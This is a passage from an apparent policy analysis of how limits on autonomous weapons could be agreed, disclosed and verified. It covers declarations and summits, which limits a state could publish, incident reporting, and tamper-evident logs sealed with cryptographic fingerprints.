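|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Targets | Military by nature, and never people | Left to each state | "Military objects" |
| Time, area and scale | Limits, without figures | No specific limits | Limits, without figures |
| Surroundings | Limits on situations, such as use only where there are no civilians | Testing within "well-defined uses" | Testing with realistic simulations |
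| Stopping | Supervision, intervention and deactivation | Ability to disengage or deactivate after unintended behaviour | Deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

The Political Declaration comes closest to the idea that design and testing should determine use. States that endorse it agree to give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses, engineer it for those uses, and test it within them throughout its life. In the notation of the rule on authorised conditions, they agree to state $D$ and ensure that $T$ covers it. However, the Declaration has no explicit rule requiring commanders to stay within $D$ or $T$. Its provision on disengagement applies when a system shows unintended behaviour, so haze alone would not trigger it.

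More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by 2024. It creates no legal duties and no body to check whether states follow it. The Biden administration promoted it, but it is unclear how much weight the current administration gives it.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support among the major powers. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, backed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The document encourages testing, risk assessment, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight. Its content overlaps heavily with the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote, so the American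 refusal shows that other states can no longer count on American support even for voluntary principles of this kind.

### Limits that inspectors can't see

If states did agree on binding limits, they would want to know whether others kept them. This would be much harder to check for autonomous weapons than for missiles and other objects that arms-control inspectors can count or measure, because the conditions of use are set in software and in orders. Two munitions that look identical may have different search times, and a technician could change those times by loading a new file as soon as the inspector has left.

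Observing a strike doesn't show whether the weapon was used within its permitted conditions either. If a munition hits a lorry 50 minutes after launch, the software may have mistaken the lorry for a tank, the army may have authorised attacks on lorries, or an operator may have chosen that lorry and steered the munition into it. An observer on the road would see the same thing in all three cases, and in the third the rules on autonomous weapons might not apply.

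A duty to publish the limits would help outsiders to judge such a strike, but its cost depends on which limits a state publishes.

| Limit | What an enemy could do if he knew it | Can a state publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longest permitted search | Hide until the time is up | Probably |
| Largest permitted area | Very little, if the location stays secret | Yes |
| Most strikes before a review | Put out cheap decoys to use them up | Probably |
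| Classes of target | Disguise tanks as something else | In general terms |
| Lowest visibility | Make just enough smoke | No |
| Largest satellite error | Set a jammer to the right power | No |

Limits on duration, area, strikes and broad classes of target are the safest for a state to publish, and the December draft lists almost exactly these. Environmental limits are dangerous to reveal. Whatever the negotiators' reasons for omitting them, a treaty could reasonably require states to disclose the first group and only to confirm that they have set environmental limits.

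### Partial answers

The least demanding step is for states to share their review procedures. The United States told the preparatory meeting that voluntary exchanges would build confidence and transparency, and India wanted the expert group to become a forum for them. Both states oppose or are wary of stronger measures, so their support gives this one a fair chance of adoption. States could share their procedures without disclosing the source code and training data that Türkiye wants to protect.

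A shared exercise would be more informative than talks about procedure, which easily become presentations of good intentions. During the August and September session, UNIDIR held four workshops in which delegates worked through its fictional scenarios, according to UNODA. States could go further and each write a specification for the same invented munition at the canal bridge. If one delegation allowed 15 minutes and another six hours, they could debate a specific difference without revealing a real weapon. The exercise would still show only how officials say they set limits, and the American audit of ten AI projects found that practice can lag well behind official procedure.

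If states declared which categories of limits they set, their exchange would relate more closely to actual weapons. A state could fill in a standard form saying that every autonomous weapon it fields has a maximum search time, a maximum area and a cap on strikes, with or without the figures. Other states could then ask about any box it left blank. A false declaration would have few consequences at first, but officers, manufacturers and allies would know it was false, and some might object.

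Disclosure to export buyers would be more practical. Armenia regretted on 3 September that the revised text did not address transfers of military technology with autonomous functions. A buyer needs to know the conditions a weapon was tested in far more than a rival does, because a munition that worked over the seller's farmland may fail in the buyer's mountains. If a rule required exporters to provide the designed and tested conditions with each weapon, buyers would have a strong interest in enforcing it and could refuse to pay without the information. The information could stay confidential. The rule would not cover weapons that a state builds for itself.

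Incident reporting could show how often limits fail. The December draft would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Because these mechanisms are internal, states would not have to tell other states about the incidents. The threshold is also too high for learning from mistakes. A strike on an empty field by a munition that has left its permitted area may not violate the law, but it involves the same fault as a strike on a farm.

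International reporting also gives states an incentive to underreport. If two states each have ten such incidents in a year, and one reports all ten while the other reports three, the state that reports fully looks more than three times as dangerous. Confidential reporting among states that use the same munition would weaken that incentive, because a recogniser that fails in haze for one army will probably fail in haze for its allies, who therefore need the warning. Rival states would learn nothing from these reports, but civilians under the flight path would still benefit.

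Logs are the most promising way to resolve disputes after a strike. Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise robotaxi accident to within hundredths of a second because the car had recorded what it sensed and did. A munition's log could record the software version, the limits the crew loaded, its readings in flight and any override. A state will not publish these logs in wartime, but it could keep them for a later inquiry.

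A state could edit a weapon's specification and flight logs before an inquiry sees them. A digital fingerprint, like the one that identifies a version of the recogniser, can reveal such edits. Before the weapon enters service, the state seals the specification, calculates the document's fingerprint and deposits only the fingerprint with a neutral body. If an inquiry later opens the document, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether the text has changed. The same method works for each day's flight logs.

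The scheme needs two safeguards to be sound. First, the state has to add a long random number to the document before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, an enemy who knew the whole document except the visibility limit, and had 100 plausible values for it, could calculate all 100 fingerprints in an instant and see which one matched. Second, the neutral body should accept only one specification for each numbered version of a weapon, so that a dishonest state can't deposit ten different ones and then reveal whichever best suits the inquiry.

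An inquiry could check a random sample of logs instead of reading them all. If 2% of flights broke their limits, a sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the munition destroys itself when it strikes, so most of its record has to reach the brigade by radio, and jamming that cuts off the operator also cuts off the log. Satellite navigation is also most likely to have failed on those flights. A sample of complete logs could therefore show no violations because the worst flights are missing from it. The launch computer can at least preserve the limits that the crew set, and inquiries could examine a flight more closely if its log has an unexplained gap.

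Fingerprints prove only that a document existed on a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. They do not prove that the state recorded the truth or that the crew followed the specification, and they are useless if the state refuses to open the file. Still, the scheme does not require states to disclose source code, training data or thresholds in peacetime, so it avoids the objections to disclosure that Türkiye put on record. It would be harder to negotiate who may demand the file after a strike.
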